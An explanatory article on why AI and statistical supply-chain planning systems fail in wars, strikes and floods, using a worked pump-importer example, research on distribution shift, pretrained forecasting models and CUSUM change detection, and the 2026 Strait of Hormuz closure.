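# Giving AI supply-chain planning systems the context they lack in wars, strikes and floods

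## What does an AI planning system know, and what counts as context?

Supply-chain planning means deciding what a company should buy, make and ship, how much and when. Companies do much of it with a planning system, software that forecasts demand and supply and proposes or places orders, production runs and shipments. The planner is the employee who reviews, corrects and approves the system's proposals. Supply chain management became a formal discipline in the 1980s, according to *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era*, a joint statement by researchers and practitioners in operations management. Since then, planning has moved from experience and intuition towards automated tools that work from data.

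Most of that data covers the company's own past sales, orders and delivery times, which are a good guide in ordinary weeks. A disruption is an event that interrupts supply, transport or normal demand, and a large one can change the supply chain so much that the records temporarily no longer describe it. Somebody then has to provide what the records lack, such as how long a strike may last or who else makes the part. Whether this helps depends on the quality of the knowledge and on what the software can do with it.

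### One planning cycle

A hypothetical company imports water pumps by sea from one factory overseas. Its database records the date and quantity of each sale. For each delivery, it records when the company placed the order and when the pumps reached the warehouse. The planning cycle starts from these records.

The system uses the sales record to forecast demand. The importer's weekly demand averages 1,000 pumps with a standard deviation of 200, so it falls between 800 and 1,200 in roughly two weeks out of three. The system uses the delivery record to estimate the lead time, which is the time from placing an order to receiving the goods. The importer's estimated lead time is 4 weeks.

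Next comes the reorder point, the stock level at which the company places a new order. It has to cover whatever customers buy while the new pumps are on their way. Expected demand over the lead time is 4 × 1,000 = 4,000 pumps, but a company that reordered at 4,000 would run short about half the time. It therefore adds safety stock, which is stock held above expected demand to absorb ordinary variation. If one week's sales do not influence the next week's, the variances of the four weeks add up to 4 × 200² = 160,000. The square root of that is 400, or 200 × √4. (It is 400 and not 800 because strong and weak weeks partly cancel.) The importer holds two standard deviations, or 800 pumps, which gives:

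reorder point = 4 × 1,000 + 2 × 200 × √4 = 4,800 pumps

When stock falls to 4,800, the system proposes an order for 8,000 pumps, enough for eight weeks. On average, 800 pumps are left when the ship arrives, so the delivery raises stock to 8,800. Four weeks later, stock is back at 4,800. If demand follows a bell curve, sales during the lead time exceed 4,800 in about one cycle out of 44. With one order every eight weeks, the importer runs out about once every seven years.

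Rules of this kind are old and still common. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* describes a closely related rule, the order-up-to rule, as widely relied on in practice. Under that rule, each order brings stock up to a fixed target.

The cycle ends with a review, in which the planner can approve the 8,000 or make an override, which is a person's change to a forecast, order or other output of the planning system. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* describes the same division of labour. Optimisation models recommend actions under stated assumptions, while managers decide which objectives matter, check that the assumptions fit the situation and make exceptions when conditions change. The importer's formula assumes that demand keeps the same average and spread, that each week's demand is independent of the others, and that the goods take four weeks to arrive. It has no terms for ports,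 ships or governments.

### The software behind the formula

Commercial systems are much larger than this but have a similar structure. The statistical part estimates averages, trends, seasonal swings and spread from past figures and projects them forward. Machine learning fits relations among many variables, for instance how promotions and weather together affect sales. An optimisation routine takes the forecasts and searches for the orders and shipments that best serve the company's objective within its limits of money, space and capacity. Where a system includes a language model, it is used to explain a proposed plan to the planner, or to turn a typed question about a late ship into a new run of the optimisation.

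Planning systems usually forecast first and optimise afterwards, but a better forecast does not always lead to a better decision. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* gives the example of a product that ships in cases of 24, for which it hardly matters whether the forecast is 63.5 units or 65.3. Similarly, if the importer's system forecasts 1,010 pumps a week instead of 1,000, the reorder point rises by 40, which is less than a day's sales. But if the ship comes two weeks late, customers will want another 2,000 pumps in the meantime. For a company like this one, the knowledge worth having is mostly about problems on the scale of the late ship.

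More advanced models do not by themselves supply that knowledge. Yossi Sheffi, who directs the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics, told a conference that machine learning, like older forecasting methods, studies past figures and extends them forward, Supply Chain Management Review reported. However, advanced demand models can draw on hundreds of variables, including some from outside the company. Whether a person has to supply a storm warning therefore depends on whether the company has bought a weather feed for its system.

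### What counts as context

Context is information that is relevant to the forecast or decision but missing from the system's numerical history. *Context is Key* (Williams, Ashok and colleagues, 2025) describes classical statistical forecasting as estimating P(future | history), the probability of each possible future given the recorded numbers, and forecasting with context as estimating P(future | history, context).

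Suppose that, based on the importer's records, the next delivery has a 95% chance of arriving within five weeks. A freight agent then writes that dockworkers at the port of arrival will stop work on Monday. With that message added to the records, the chance might be 20%. (Both figures are invented.) The records haven't changed, so a system that reads only them will still estimate 95%.

Williams and colleagues admit only relevant context, which they define as context that does not increase a forecast's expected error on a chosen measure. This definition suits their benchmark of 71 forecasting tasks, for which they wrote the context by hand. Human reviewers found the context relevant in 95% of the instances they checked. A planner has no such guarantee, because the freight agent may be repeating a rumour. The planner has to decide what to do with the message before anyone can tell whether it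 is relevant in this sense.

The benchmark's catalogue of context is also useful outside the benchmark. Some context holds at all times: solar power output falls to zero every night, and pumps that farmers buy for irrigation sell best before the dry months. Some concerns the future, such as a stock shortage that will limit sales, or the dockworkers' strike. Context can also correct how a forecaster reads past data. Williams and colleagues mention odd patterns caused by sensor maintenance, which a forecaster should disregard. The importer's equivalent would be two weeks of zero sales in March, when customers wanted pumps and the warehouse had none. The last two kinds of context concern which other variables move together with the series and which cause it to move. The difference matters when somebody proposes to predict pump sales from, say, the price of hoses.

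All of these improve a forecast, but *Technology is not enough* (Sheffi, 2024) uses "context" more broadly, for "the environment, setting and circumstances in which something exists or happens". Sheffi includes the moral code, reasonable goals and common sense that people apply without noticing. His example is a textbook on the biology of flies. In April 2011 two booksellers on Amazon had each set a program to price the book based on the other's price, one slightly below it and the other above. The programs drove the price up to $23,698,655.93, while other sellers were offering used copies for $35. The programs, which did no forecasting, lacked the common sense that no one pays $23 million for a textbook.

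Context needs the broad definition because a plan includes decisions as well as predictions. If the importer has 800 pumps left and two customers each want all of them, knowing that one is draining a flooded town doesn't change the demand forecast, but it may well determine who gets the pumps.

Sheffi also describes how the 2008 financial crisis affected Shaw's Supermarkets, a New England grocer. The company expected to be fairly safe because people must eat, and total unit sales of food did hold up. But shoppers moved from expensive items to store brands, pasta and soup, and staff had to adjust the computer's sales forecasts by hand. The forecasting system lacked one simple fact, that a recession had begun, and some idea of how people shop when they are worried about money.

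A person who supplies such information to a planning system is a contextualiser. The term describes a function rather than an established job title. A planner performs it by changing the lead time from 4 weeks to 10, a buyer by passing on what the factory manager said by phone, and a risk analyst by estimating how long a border will stay shut. The visitors whom companies sent to key suppliers in 2008 also performed it. Sheffi says they judged a supplier's financial health by walking through its offices and factories and noting the stock, how busy or quiet the place was, and the mood of the workers. Employers hire contextualisers under other names. *Augmentation or overwhelm?*, by Shurrab and Jonsson, compares job specifications for core supply chain planning roles at firms that have adopted generative AI, including Amazon and Tesla, with those at firms that have not.

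### Often, rarely, never

How much context a planning system needs depends on how often similar events appear in its data. Storms that delay a ship by a few days are common enough to leave a pattern in the delivery record. A long port strike may appear once, if at all, and a war that closes a route for the first time will not appear.

The planning system has few deliveries to learn from. The importer orders once every eight weeks, so five years of business yield 260 weekly sales figures but only about 32 deliveries. If storms delay one delivery in ten, the record includes about three delays. That is enough for the system to detect that a four-week delivery sometimes takes five, and for the company to raise its safety stock accordingly. It needs more stock because a delivery one week late leaves it to meet five weeks of demand, or 5,000 pumps on average, with the 4,800 it had when it placed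 the order.

If a long strike happens once in ten years on average, five years of records have about a 40% chance of including at least one. Even then, the system has a single figure to learn from, say one delivery of 11 weeks among 31 deliveries of 4. Averaging it in raises the estimated lead time to 4.2 weeks and the reorder point to about 5,040. That is more stock than the company needs in a normal year, but far less than the 11,000 pumps that customers would want during another such strike. Discarding the figure as an outlier is no better, because the planner needs to know whether a strike is coming now, which an average of past deliveries can't show.

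A record with no cases of an event provides very little information about its risk. Thirty-two deliveries without a closed route are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence, with a chance of closure as high as 9% per delivery, but also with a chance of one in a million. Narrowing that range requires information from outside the record.

These classes describe the data, not the events themselves. A strike is routine at a port where dockworkers walk out every spring, and two years of company records will cover fewer kinds of disruption than thirty years of records.

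The Strait of Hormuz, the passage out of the Persian Gulf that carries roughly a fifth of the world's oil and liquefied natural gas, shows why the distinction matters. After war broke out between the United States and Iran on 28 February 2026, traffic almost stopped. UNCTAD's *Hormuz disruption deepens global economic strain across trade, prices and finance* reports that ship transits fell by about 95%, from around 130 a day in February to 6 in March. Sources disagree about whether the strait had been closed before. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Iran had often threatened to close it but had never attempted to, while Fortune (2026) wrote that naval mines completely shut down traffic during the Iran-Iraq war of the 1980s. In either case, a company whose delivery records begin in 2015 has no earlier closure in them for a planning system to use.

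Delivery records also do not show how the strait was closed. According to Michigan Public, Iran did not need a blockade because, after several drone strikes near the strait, insurers would not cover the ships and shipping companies would not risk the passage without insurance. Anyone trying to work out in March whether a cargo would sail had to know what the insurers had decided.

People can lack this context too. Axios' *A closed Strait of Hormuz was once unthinkable* (2026) describes two exercises in which energy experts considered a full closure and left it out. At the first, in 2007, the idea "was laughed out of the room", according to Sam Ori, who worked on it. The second, in 2022, was a task force led by representatives of member countries of the International Energy Agency (IEA). One of its members said they omitted a closure because it had never happened and because it would have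 called for a response beyond what the agency could coordinate. The first reason is the same inference that a model makes from a record with no closures. The IEA replied that it had long considered a closure in its emergency planning, including in 2019. Militaries had also modelled conflict in the strait extensively, but usually apart from the energy planners and economists, so some of the context existed in offices that the planners did not consult.

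By late November 2026 the Strait of Hormuz was partly open. Khaleej Times' *Is Strait of Hormuz open today?* (2026) cites an incomplete count of about 32 crossings a day with American assistance, compared with an average of about 138 vessels a day in 2025. Companies that ship through the Gulf now have records of nine months of disrupted deliveries, and a model can learn from them how long a voyage takes under these conditions. The companies still have no record of how such a closure ends.

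## Why do models trained on the past fail in a war, a strike or a flood?

Suppose the importer's stock falls to 4,800 pumps and the planner approves the usual order for 8,000. On the same day, dockworkers at the port of arrival walk out, and the lead time rises from 4 weeks to 10. At 1,000 pumps a week, the stock lasts 4.8 weeks. Customers will want about 10,000 pumps before the ship unloads, so the company will be about 5,200 short and have nothing to sell for about five weeks.

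The system's records show no change until week 10, because a lead time enters the delivery record only when the goods reach the warehouse. Suppose the system then corrects its estimate by 20% of the error, a common method known as exponential smoothing:

new estimate = old estimate + 0.2 × (latest lead time − old estimate)

The first late delivery raises the estimate from 4 weeks to 5.2, which gives a reorder point of about 6,100 pumps. If the second delivery also takes 10 weeks, the company runs short again, this time by about 3,900 pumps, and the estimate rises to 6.16 weeks. The estimate reaches 9 weeks after eight late deliveries, which take about a year and a half at one every ten weeks.

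After the first late delivery, a correction of 80% would bring the estimate to 8.8 weeks, but it would also make the estimate jump whenever a storm held up a ship. If delivery times vary independently around a steady average, the variance of the estimate is α / (2 − α) times the variance of a single delivery time, where α is the share of the error that the system corrects. That is 11% when α is 20%, and 67% when α is 80%. A 20% correction is therefore sensible for ordinary years. No setting prevents the first shortage, because the stock runs out in week 5 and the first correction comes in week 10.

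A freight agent's message about the strike would give the company almost five weeks to find other pumps or ration the ones it has, even though the ship would arrive no sooner.

The strike causes a distribution shift, which is a difference between the conditions in a model's training data and those in which the company uses the model. The shift is temporary if the dockworkers return and ships unload on time again. If the shipping line moves to a more distant port for good, the move is a structural break, a lasting change in the process that generates the data, so that old relationships no longer hold. After one late ship, the delivery record looks the same in both cases, but the company should raise its reorder point permanently only if the line has moved.

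Slow learning is only part of the problem. Models with far more data than the importer's also fail in disruptions, for four separate reasons.

### The relation between inputs and outcomes changes

A demand model estimates how sales depend on inputs such as price, season and recent sales. In some disruptions the inputs look ordinary but customers respond to them differently. Shaw's Supermarkets had this problem in the 2008 recession, when shoppers moved to cheaper food, a shift that total unit sales alone would not have shown. Expensive items sold poorly at prices and times of year that used to bring strong sales, and Sheffi reports that the old data could not help the company forecast sales during the recession.

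In SupplyChainBrain's *Forecasting on the Down Side* (2009), Larry Lapide of the MIT Center for Transportation and Logistics divided the variation in demand into promotions and special events, economic conditions, seasons, trends, and a part that is hard to explain. While the economy grows, the trend accounts for much of the variation. In a recession, economic conditions and promotions matter more, and trend and season matter less. A model fitted during the growth years therefore gives too much weight to the trend in a recession, for every product at once.

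Buying patterns changed twice during the 2020 pandemic. Sheffi lists surges in sales of toilet paper, pasta, consumer electronics and exercise equipment, and slumps in restaurant meals, cars, business clothing and cosmetics. Less than a year after the surge, toilet paper sales were below their pre-pandemic level. Car sales rebounded so fast that cars ran short. Forecasters who relied on pre-pandemic data were misled in the spring of 2020, as was anyone who used that spring's data to plan for the following winter. *DriftGuard* (2026), a paper on supply-chain forecasting, cites later analyses of models from M5, a large retail forecasting competition. Accuracy fell substantially when researchers trained such models on pre-pandemic data and tested them on later sales.

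Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, is a rare case with published figures on a model's accuracy before and after a disruption. Its model predicts whether a shopper will find a given item in a given store. In March 2020, customers who had normally bought toilet paper only now and then emptied the shelves of it, and past stock records became a poor guide to what was available. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that the model's accuracy fell from 93% to 61%. The figures are Instacart's own, and the article doesn't explain how the company calculates them. They also concern stock on shelves, not demand.

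### An input never varied in the training data

Suppose the importer adds a column to its delivery record that contains 1 if the port was open and 0 if it was closed, and fits the simplest possible model:

lead time = a + b × open

The port was open for all 32 deliveries, so every entry in the column is 1. The data therefore show only that a + b = 4. The values a = 4 and b = 0 fit perfectly, but so do a = 50 and b = −46. The model's forecast for a closed port is a, which could be anything. In practice, the software usually drops a constant column or sets its weight to zero, so the forecast stays at 4 weeks even after someone enters that the port has closed.

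More sophisticated models have the same difficulty. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) reports that the leading entries in M5 used gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. A decision tree splits the data by the value of an input, so it cannot split on a column that has only one value. Five more years of deliveries through an open port would not help, because they would only add rows with the same value.

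A model can fail even when the relations between causes and effects have not changed. Closed ports have always delayed ships, but the importer's data contain no example of a closure. Often the data don't even have a column for the relevant condition, because few companies record a condition that is always met. Before March 2026, a company shipping through the Strait of Hormuz had little reason to record for each voyage that insurers had agreed to cover the ship.

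### Somebody removed the past crises

Analysts routinely delete or correct unusual figures before they train a model, often for good reasons. *The challenges and realities of retailing in a COVID-19 world* (2021) forecast a company's payments and number of buyers as they would have been without the pandemic, so it used data from 2015 to 2019 and left out 2020. A separate forecast in the study included the effect of Covid-19.

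Keeping only the cleaned file causes problems. If the importer once waited 11 weeks for a delivery during a strike and deletes the record of that delivery, the system has no evidence that such a delay can happen.

The 2021 study treated another kind of unusual week differently. It kept the weeks of Black Friday and Cyber Monday in the data and marked them with a flag, so that the model could estimate their effect separately. The importer could mark its 11-week delivery as a strike in the same way, and the system would then estimate that a strike adds 7 weeks. One case is a weak basis for that number, and somebody still has to set the flag when the next strike begins. (Black Friday is in the calendar.)

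### Recorded sales understate demand

A sales record shows what customers bought, which may be less than they wanted if the shelf was empty. *The Data Debt of Stockouts* (2026), a paper on inventory control, gives the example of a shop that sells four units in a day. If the shop has stock left, demand was four, but if it has none left, demand was at least four, and the record cannot show how much higher it was.

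Stockouts distort forecasts even in ordinary times. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) provides hourly sales and stock data for 863 fresh products from 898 stores in 18 Chinese cities. The share of products out of stock falls below 2% after restocking at 6 a.m. and reaches 26% by 8 p.m. Forecasts based on raw sales underestimated demand by 7.37%. Low forecasts lead to small orders, which leave more shelves empty and reduce recorded sales further.

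In the importer's strike, customers wanted 10,000 pumps over ten weeks, but the company recorded sales of only 4,800. If the system averages the last 52 weeks, it estimates demand at 900 pumps a week instead of 1,000, although demand hasn't fallen. The weeks with no sales also make demand look more erratic, which raises the safety stock. The two errors may roughly cancel out in this example, but the company can't rely on that.

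Wang and colleagues could correct for the missing sales because their data mark every hour in which a product was out of stock. They estimated demand in those hours from the other hours, the weather and the promotions. This reduced the underestimate to nearly zero and made forecasts 2.73% more accurate. Nobody can observe true demand while a product is out of stock, so they tested the method by hiding sales from hours when stock was available. This is a fair test for a product that sells out on an ordinary evening. But after a flood, when a whole district needs pumps, demand during the weeks without stock may not resemble any on record, and the sales staff who answered the phone would have a better idea of it.

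Delivery records can hide information in the same way. In week 7 of the strike, the importer's order is still at sea, so its lead time is at least 7 weeks. A system that learns only from completed deliveries does not use this information.

### Retraining on recent data

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on data from the disruption, as Instacart did in 2020. It cut the training data for its availability model from several weeks of shoppers' reports to at most ten days. It also updated its predictions every hour instead of every three, and its engineers adjusted the model's settings. Vanian reports that the metric was at about 85% by June, so the company had recovered three quarters of the loss. But shops had also had three months to restock by then, and without a comparison it is impossible to tell how much of the recovery came from the retraining.

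Instacart later wrote that its models adapt slowly to abrupt changes because they need many observations. Staff knew something had changed before the models had enough data to show it, so they adjusted the thresholds that control which items customers can order. An item is available to order only if its predicted chance of being in stock reaches the threshold. A higher threshold hides more items that are on the shelf, but fewer customers order something that isn't there. The company could set different thresholds for different retailers, places and kinds of product without training a new model. The thresholds remained useful when floods in New York and a shortage of baby formula later caused smaller spikes in cancelled orders.

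Instacart makes predictions for hundreds of millions of items and collects a great many observations in ten days. The importer gets one late delivery in ten weeks. Retraining therefore works much better for predicting sales in a large retail chain than for predicting lead times on one sea route.

How often to retrain is also unclear. *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025) found that the best interval for predicting a single figure was three to four weeks on one retail data set and eight to ten weeks on another. For predicting a range of outcomes, the best intervals were about two and four weeks. These schedules may suit gradual change but are too slow for a shock that empties shelves within days.

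A company could also discard all data from before the disruption. *Retail Analytics in the New Normal* (2023) considers this for the pandemic but warns that it may not be feasible, because many models need a large amount of training data. A model that adapts quickly to a disruption can also be wrong when the disruption ends. If the importer had corrected its lead-time estimate by 80% of each error, two late deliveries would have raised the estimate to 9.76 weeks and the reorder point to about 11,000 pumps. If the strike had then ended, the reorder point would have stayed 6,200 pumps too high until a ship arrived on time and the system corrected the estimate.

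Supply Chain Management Review's *AI without context is operational risk* also warns that a lead-time estimate that was accurate in the second quarter may mislead in the fourth. It recommends that companies store every such fact with the period for which it is valid. For a strike, someone has to enter the start date and, as soon as the strike is over, the end date. The company can then retrain its model on data from the strike and stop using that data once the strike ends.

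### Adding outside variables

A model can also receive information from outside the company. *Short-Term Electricity Demand Forecasting for New England* (2026), for instance, compares models that use Covid-19 indicators together with the weather and the calendar. Such indicators may help a model distinguish pandemic weeks from ordinary ones, but they were not available in 2019.

Variables that change often are easier to use. In Wang and colleagues' data, demand for vegetables is 11% higher when it rains, and promotions raise sales by a median of 43%. The company can also know about both in advance, at least roughly. To forecast seven days ahead, Wang and colleagues assume that promotions are available from marketing plans, holidays from the calendar and rain from the weather forecast.

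Newer models use such inputs better, but they still need them. *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* describes two of these models. TimesFM 2.5, a pretrained model, first fits a simple linear relation between sales and the known future inputs, then forecasts what that relation doesn't explain. Timestral 1.0, which the French company Mistral released in October 2026, processes the future inputs inside the model itself.

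For the importer, the corresponding input is whether the port will be open in each of the next ten weeks. A data feed can show that the port is closed today, but nobody publishes in advance when a strike will end, so a person, or perhaps a language model that reads the news, has to estimate the date. Given that date, a formula as simple as the importer's can calculate the shortage.

An outside feed also doesn't fix the constant column, because the model still needs past closures to learn their effect. Pooling data helps. If each of 50 ports has a long strike once in ten years, a freight company with records from all of them sees about five a year. The importer could buy those records and learn how long ships usually wait. It would still have to judge whether this strike resembles the others, which depends on factors like the size of the strike fund and whether the government is likely to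 intervene.

### Using a pretrained model

Time-series foundation models take pooling much further. Their developers train them on thousands of series from many fields, and a user can then apply them to a new series without further training. The training data may include a collapse and recovery that resembles the importer's.

These models cope well with one kind of shift, for a reason that is easy to derive. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, studied two of them, Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5. Before it makes a forecast, Chronos-2 subtracts the average of the recent history and divides by the standard deviation. Afterwards it reverses both steps. If every figure x in the history becomes ax + b, with a greater than zero, the standardised history remains exactly the same, so the forecast f changes in the same way as the data:

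f(ax + b) = a f(x) + b

If the importer's sales had tripled a year ago and kept their old pattern, the model would receive its usual input and forecast three times as many pumps. Bishi and colleagues confirmed this property on the released models, then tested them on nine shifts in road-traffic data, such as from weekdays to weekends. In seven of the nine, the error stayed the same or fell. But on weekends in one data set, the error rose by up to 29%, although standard statistical measures rated that shift the mildest of the data set's three. The level of traffic had changed less than in the other two shifts, but its pattern over the day was different.

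Bishi and colleagues also tried to fix the weekend forecasts by letting a model adapt to new data as it arrived, but this failed. A simple rule that chose between forecasts by date and time had an average error of 21.6 vehicles per quarter of an hour, compared with 23.8 for TimesFM and 26.1 for Chronos-2. Models trained specifically on the traffic data were more accurate still.

The formula also assumes that the historical data already reflect the shift. On the first day of a strike they don't, so the forecast stays the same and is wrong by the full size of the change.

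Live forecasts show this delay. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested pretrained models by having them forecast public data series before the outcomes existed, so the answers could not have been in their training data. The pretrained models generally beat classical statistical methods across ten data sets. But when the flow of the Potomac River dropped rapidly, all the models that the study highlights reacted too slowly and forecast too much water. Several also underestimated a sharp rise in air pollution. Because the models often made the same mistake at the same time, a planner learns little from agreement among four of them about whether a sudden change is coming. None of the series came from a supply chain, but the importer may face a similar problem when conditions change faster than the forecast.

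Tests on pandemic data are somewhat more encouraging. In *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation Models* (2025), forecast errors on economic data peaked between 2020 and 2022 and in some cases doubled, but two pretrained models, Chronos and Moirai, held up best. However, both date from after the pandemic began, and their training data may include data from it. Bishi and colleagues warn that public training collections contain exact copies of standard test data.

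A model can also indicate uncertainty by forecasting a range. *Methodological Insights into Structural Causal Modelling and Uncertainty-Aware Forecasting for Economic Indicators* (2025) applied Chronos to unemployment figures. Its ranges contained about 81% of 42 observations and widened after shocks. For the importer, a wider range after the first late delivery would justify more safety stock for the next order but would come too late to help with the current one.

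*How Foundational are Foundation Models for Time Series Forecasting?* (2025) found that a pretrained model's accuracy without further training is highly sensitive to how closely the new data resemble its training data. A model trained on data from a hundred port strikes may well forecast the rest of a strike better than the importer's formula, once the data include a few weeks of that strike. Before then, someone has to supply the information that a strike has begun, and the model needs a way to take it in. *Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025), which deals with supply chains, notes that such models often overlook information from outside the time series.

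### Training on simulated disruptions

If a company's records include no port closures, it can simulate some. *Supply Chain Management in the AI Era* describes how researchers handle decisions with little data by first training a model on a lot of synthetic data that reflects expert knowledge of operations, then adjusting it with a few real observations. The importer could simulate 10,000 deliveries, with the port closed during some of them, and train its system on the result. The port column would then vary, so the system could learn to order earlier and in larger quantities when a closure is likely.

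But the programmer has to decide how often the port closes in the simulation and for how long. Suppose a closure always raises the lead time to 10 weeks, the system has no advance warning of which deliveries it will affect, and the company wants to run out no more often than before, in about one cycle out of 44. If the simulation closes the port for 1% of deliveries, the reorder point has to be about 4,900 pumps. If it closes the port for 9%, the reorder point has to be about 10,400, because the company would miss its target unless its stock lasted through most of the closures. Because the importer's 32 deliveries without a closure are compatible with both rates, simulating more deliveries can't show which is right, and somebody who knows the port has to choose.

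A simulation also contains only the disruptions that its programmers thought of. A system trained on a simulated naval blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, for example, could have learned to watch for warships, but in March 2026 it would have needed to watch insurers instead.

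## How does a company notice that its model no longer fits?

A planning system keeps producing forecasts after its model stops fitting, and they look no different from before. The company can find out from forecast errors, once enough have accumulated, or from someone who hears about the change in conditions before then.

A useful check has to catch a lasting rise in demand without reacting to a single week of high sales, which is weak evidence of a change. The importer usually sells 1,000 pumps a week, but chance alone brings sales of 1,200 or more in about one week out of six. If demand settles at 1,200, however, customers will want 4,800 pumps over the four-week lead time, which is the entire reorder point. The company will then run out in about half of its cycles instead of one in 44.

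### An alarm that adds up errors

Quality engineers in factories have long used the cumulative-sum alarm, or CUSUM, for this. Each week the software divides the forecast error (actual sales minus forecast) by the usual standard deviation of such errors. The result is z, which is 1 for a week with sales of 1,200. The software then updates a running sum and raises an alarm when the sum passes a limit h:

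S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − k)

While the forecast is right, z averages zero, and subtracting k pulls the sum S back towards zero. S can't go below zero, so a quiet year doesn't delay a later alarm. With k = 0.5 and demand at 1,200, S grows by an average of 0.5 a week and takes about ten weeks to reach a limit of 5. With demand at 1,600, it grows by an average of 2.5 a week and passes the limit in two or three weeks.

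Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the shift that the company most wants to catch. The reason is a short calculation. If errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the logarithm of how much better a shift of δ explains an error z than no shift does is:

δz − δ²/2 = δ(z − δ/2)

When k = δ/2, each week adds to S in proportion to that week's evidence for a shift, and the alarm goes off when the accumulated evidence passes a fixed threshold.

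The limit h sets the balance between speed and false alarms. The table below lists the average waiting times that the software company SAS publishes for k = 0.5, and adds the weekly number of false alarms for a company that runs the check on 10,000 products.

| Limit h | Periods to detect a shift of 1 standard deviation | Periods to detect a shift of 3 | Periods between false alarms, one sum | Periods between false alarms, two sums | False alarms a week, 10,000 products, two sums |
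|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 | 2.2 | 335 | 168 | 60 |
| 5 | 10.4 | 2.6 | 931 | 465 | 21 |
| 6 | 12.4 | 3.0 | 2,553 | 1,277 | 8 |

The formula above catches only demand higher than forecast. To catch a fall as well, the company runs a second sum with the sign of z reversed. The familiar figure of one false alarm every 465 periods applies to the two sums together. With the first sum alone, a false alarm comes every 931 periods, or about 11 times a week across 10,000 products.

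A simpler check, the Shewhart chart, raises an alarm when a single error exceeds three standard deviations. According to the statistics software maker JMP, the Shewhart chart takes about 44 periods to catch a shift of one standard deviation, compared with 10.4 for CUSUM. After a shift of three standard deviations, half of all errors exceed the limit, so the Shewhart chart needs only two periods on average. Adding up errors, as CUSUM does, therefore helps detect slow changes in taste or competition, but hardly helps at all with a flood that triples orders overnight.

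A company with many products can also average its forecast errors across them. Suppose a recession lowers demand for each of 100 products by a quarter of a standard deviation. The alarm takes about 140 weeks to detect the fall if it checks each product separately. If the errors are usually independent, the standard deviation of their average is a tenth of that of a single error. The same fall then amounts to 2.5 standard deviations, which the alarm detects in about three weeks.

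The published waiting times assume a fixed forecast and independent errors. Many planning systems correct their forecasts every week, which keeps the alarm from detecting the shift. If the importer's system corrects its demand forecast by 20% of each error and demand rises to 1,200, the average errors are 1, 0.8, 0.64 and so on. After k is subtracted from each, they add up to less than 1, far below the limit of 5. The forecast catches up, but the planner gets no signal that demand changed. One solution is to run the alarm against a second forecast that the system does not correct for several months.

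None of this would have prevented the importer's shortage in the dock strike. Its sales stay normal until the warehouse empties in week 5. The second sum then rises by 4.5 a week and passes the limit in week 7, after staff have been turning customers away for two weeks. A list of overdue orders would reveal the problem sooner. If 95% of deliveries arrive within five weeks, an order still at sea after five weeks is worth a phone call, but the stock is already gone by then.

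### What a person can learn earlier

Suppose instead that the dockworkers' union holds a strike ballot and announces the result six weeks before the walkout. An extra order placed that day reaches the warehouse in four weeks, two weeks before the port closes. If the importer would otherwise have 4,800 pumps when the strike starts, the extra 8,000 bring its stock to 12,800, enough for the ten weeks.

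The two sides may still settle after the ballot, but the buyer can act on a fairly small chance of a strike. If storing the extra pumps costs $16,000 and the shortage would cost $104,000 in lost profit (both figures are invented), the order is worth placing whenever the chance of a strike is above about 15%.

A company can learn that its model will be wrong before the error occurs if it hears about the cause. A flood warning may come only a few days ahead, which is too late to bring in pumps by ship but early enough to hold some back for the district that will need them. The sales record shows the flood only after customers have started buying. Similarly, a factory manager may call about a broken casting machine weeks before the breakdown makes a delivery late.

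A planner who has heard rumours about a new competitor could also make the alarm more sensitive, without changing the forecast, by resetting its sums to half the limit instead of zero. SigmaXL, another maker of statistics software, calculates that starting the sums there cuts the average time to catch a shift of one standard deviation from 10.4 periods to 6.4. The average time between false alarms also falls, from 465 periods to 430.

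### Do people recognise change in the numbers?

Some companies rely on planners to spot a change by looking at recent sales. Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, tested this ability in a simplified form. A computer drew balls from a bin that held mostly red ones, and before any draw it might switch permanently to a bin that held mostly blue ones. Participants knew the mix in each bin and the chance of a switch. In the first experiment, 40 people saw series of ten draws and estimated after each draw the probability that the switch had happened. The 12 settings combined mixes from 60:40 to 90:10 with switch chances from 2% to 20% per draw.

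The right answer depends on the setting. Suppose the first two balls are blue. With a 60:40 mix and a 5% chance of a switch, the probability that the switch has happened is 17% under Bayes' rule. With a 90:10 mix and a 20% chance, it is about 96%. Participants did not allow enough for this. In the most stable setting with the least clear signals, a blue ball should have raised their estimates by about 6 percentage points, but the actual increase was 2. In the least stable setting with the clearest signals, it should have raised them by 23 points, but the actual increase was 12.

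People reacted too weakly in 11 of the 12 settings, so this experiment alone gives little sign of overreaction. In a second one, with 32 people, Massey and Wu chose the draws so that the correct final probability was nearly the same in every setting, and the pattern remained. In a third, 50 people predicted the colour of the next ball and earned 9 cents per correct answer. They should have switched to blue as soon as the blue bin became the more likely source. In the most stable and noisiest setting, they switched when the probability of the blue bin was only 11% on average, and in the least stable and clearest one they waited until it was 90%.

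In *Demand Forecasting Behavior*, Kremer, Moritz and Siemsen (2011) studied the same question in demand forecasting. Students forecast a series of sales figures in which some shocks lasted one period and others changed the level permanently. The best forecast corrects the old one by a share α of the latest error, which is the same smoothing rule that the importer's system uses for lead times.

The best α is 2 / (1 + √(1 + 4n²/c²)), where c is the spread of the permanent shocks and n is the spread of the temporary ones. If nothing ever changes permanently, α should be 0, because the latest error is pure noise. For c = 40 and n = 10, α should be 0.94.

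The original study had 43 students in each of these two settings. Katok, Hyndman and colleagues (2023), in *Replication Report for "Demand Forecasting Behavior"*, repeated both with 135 students in Texas and 139 in Michigan. The weights that the students actually gave to the latest error were:

| Setting | Best weight | Original | Texas | Michigan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No permanent change | 0 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.29 |
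| Large permanent changes | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

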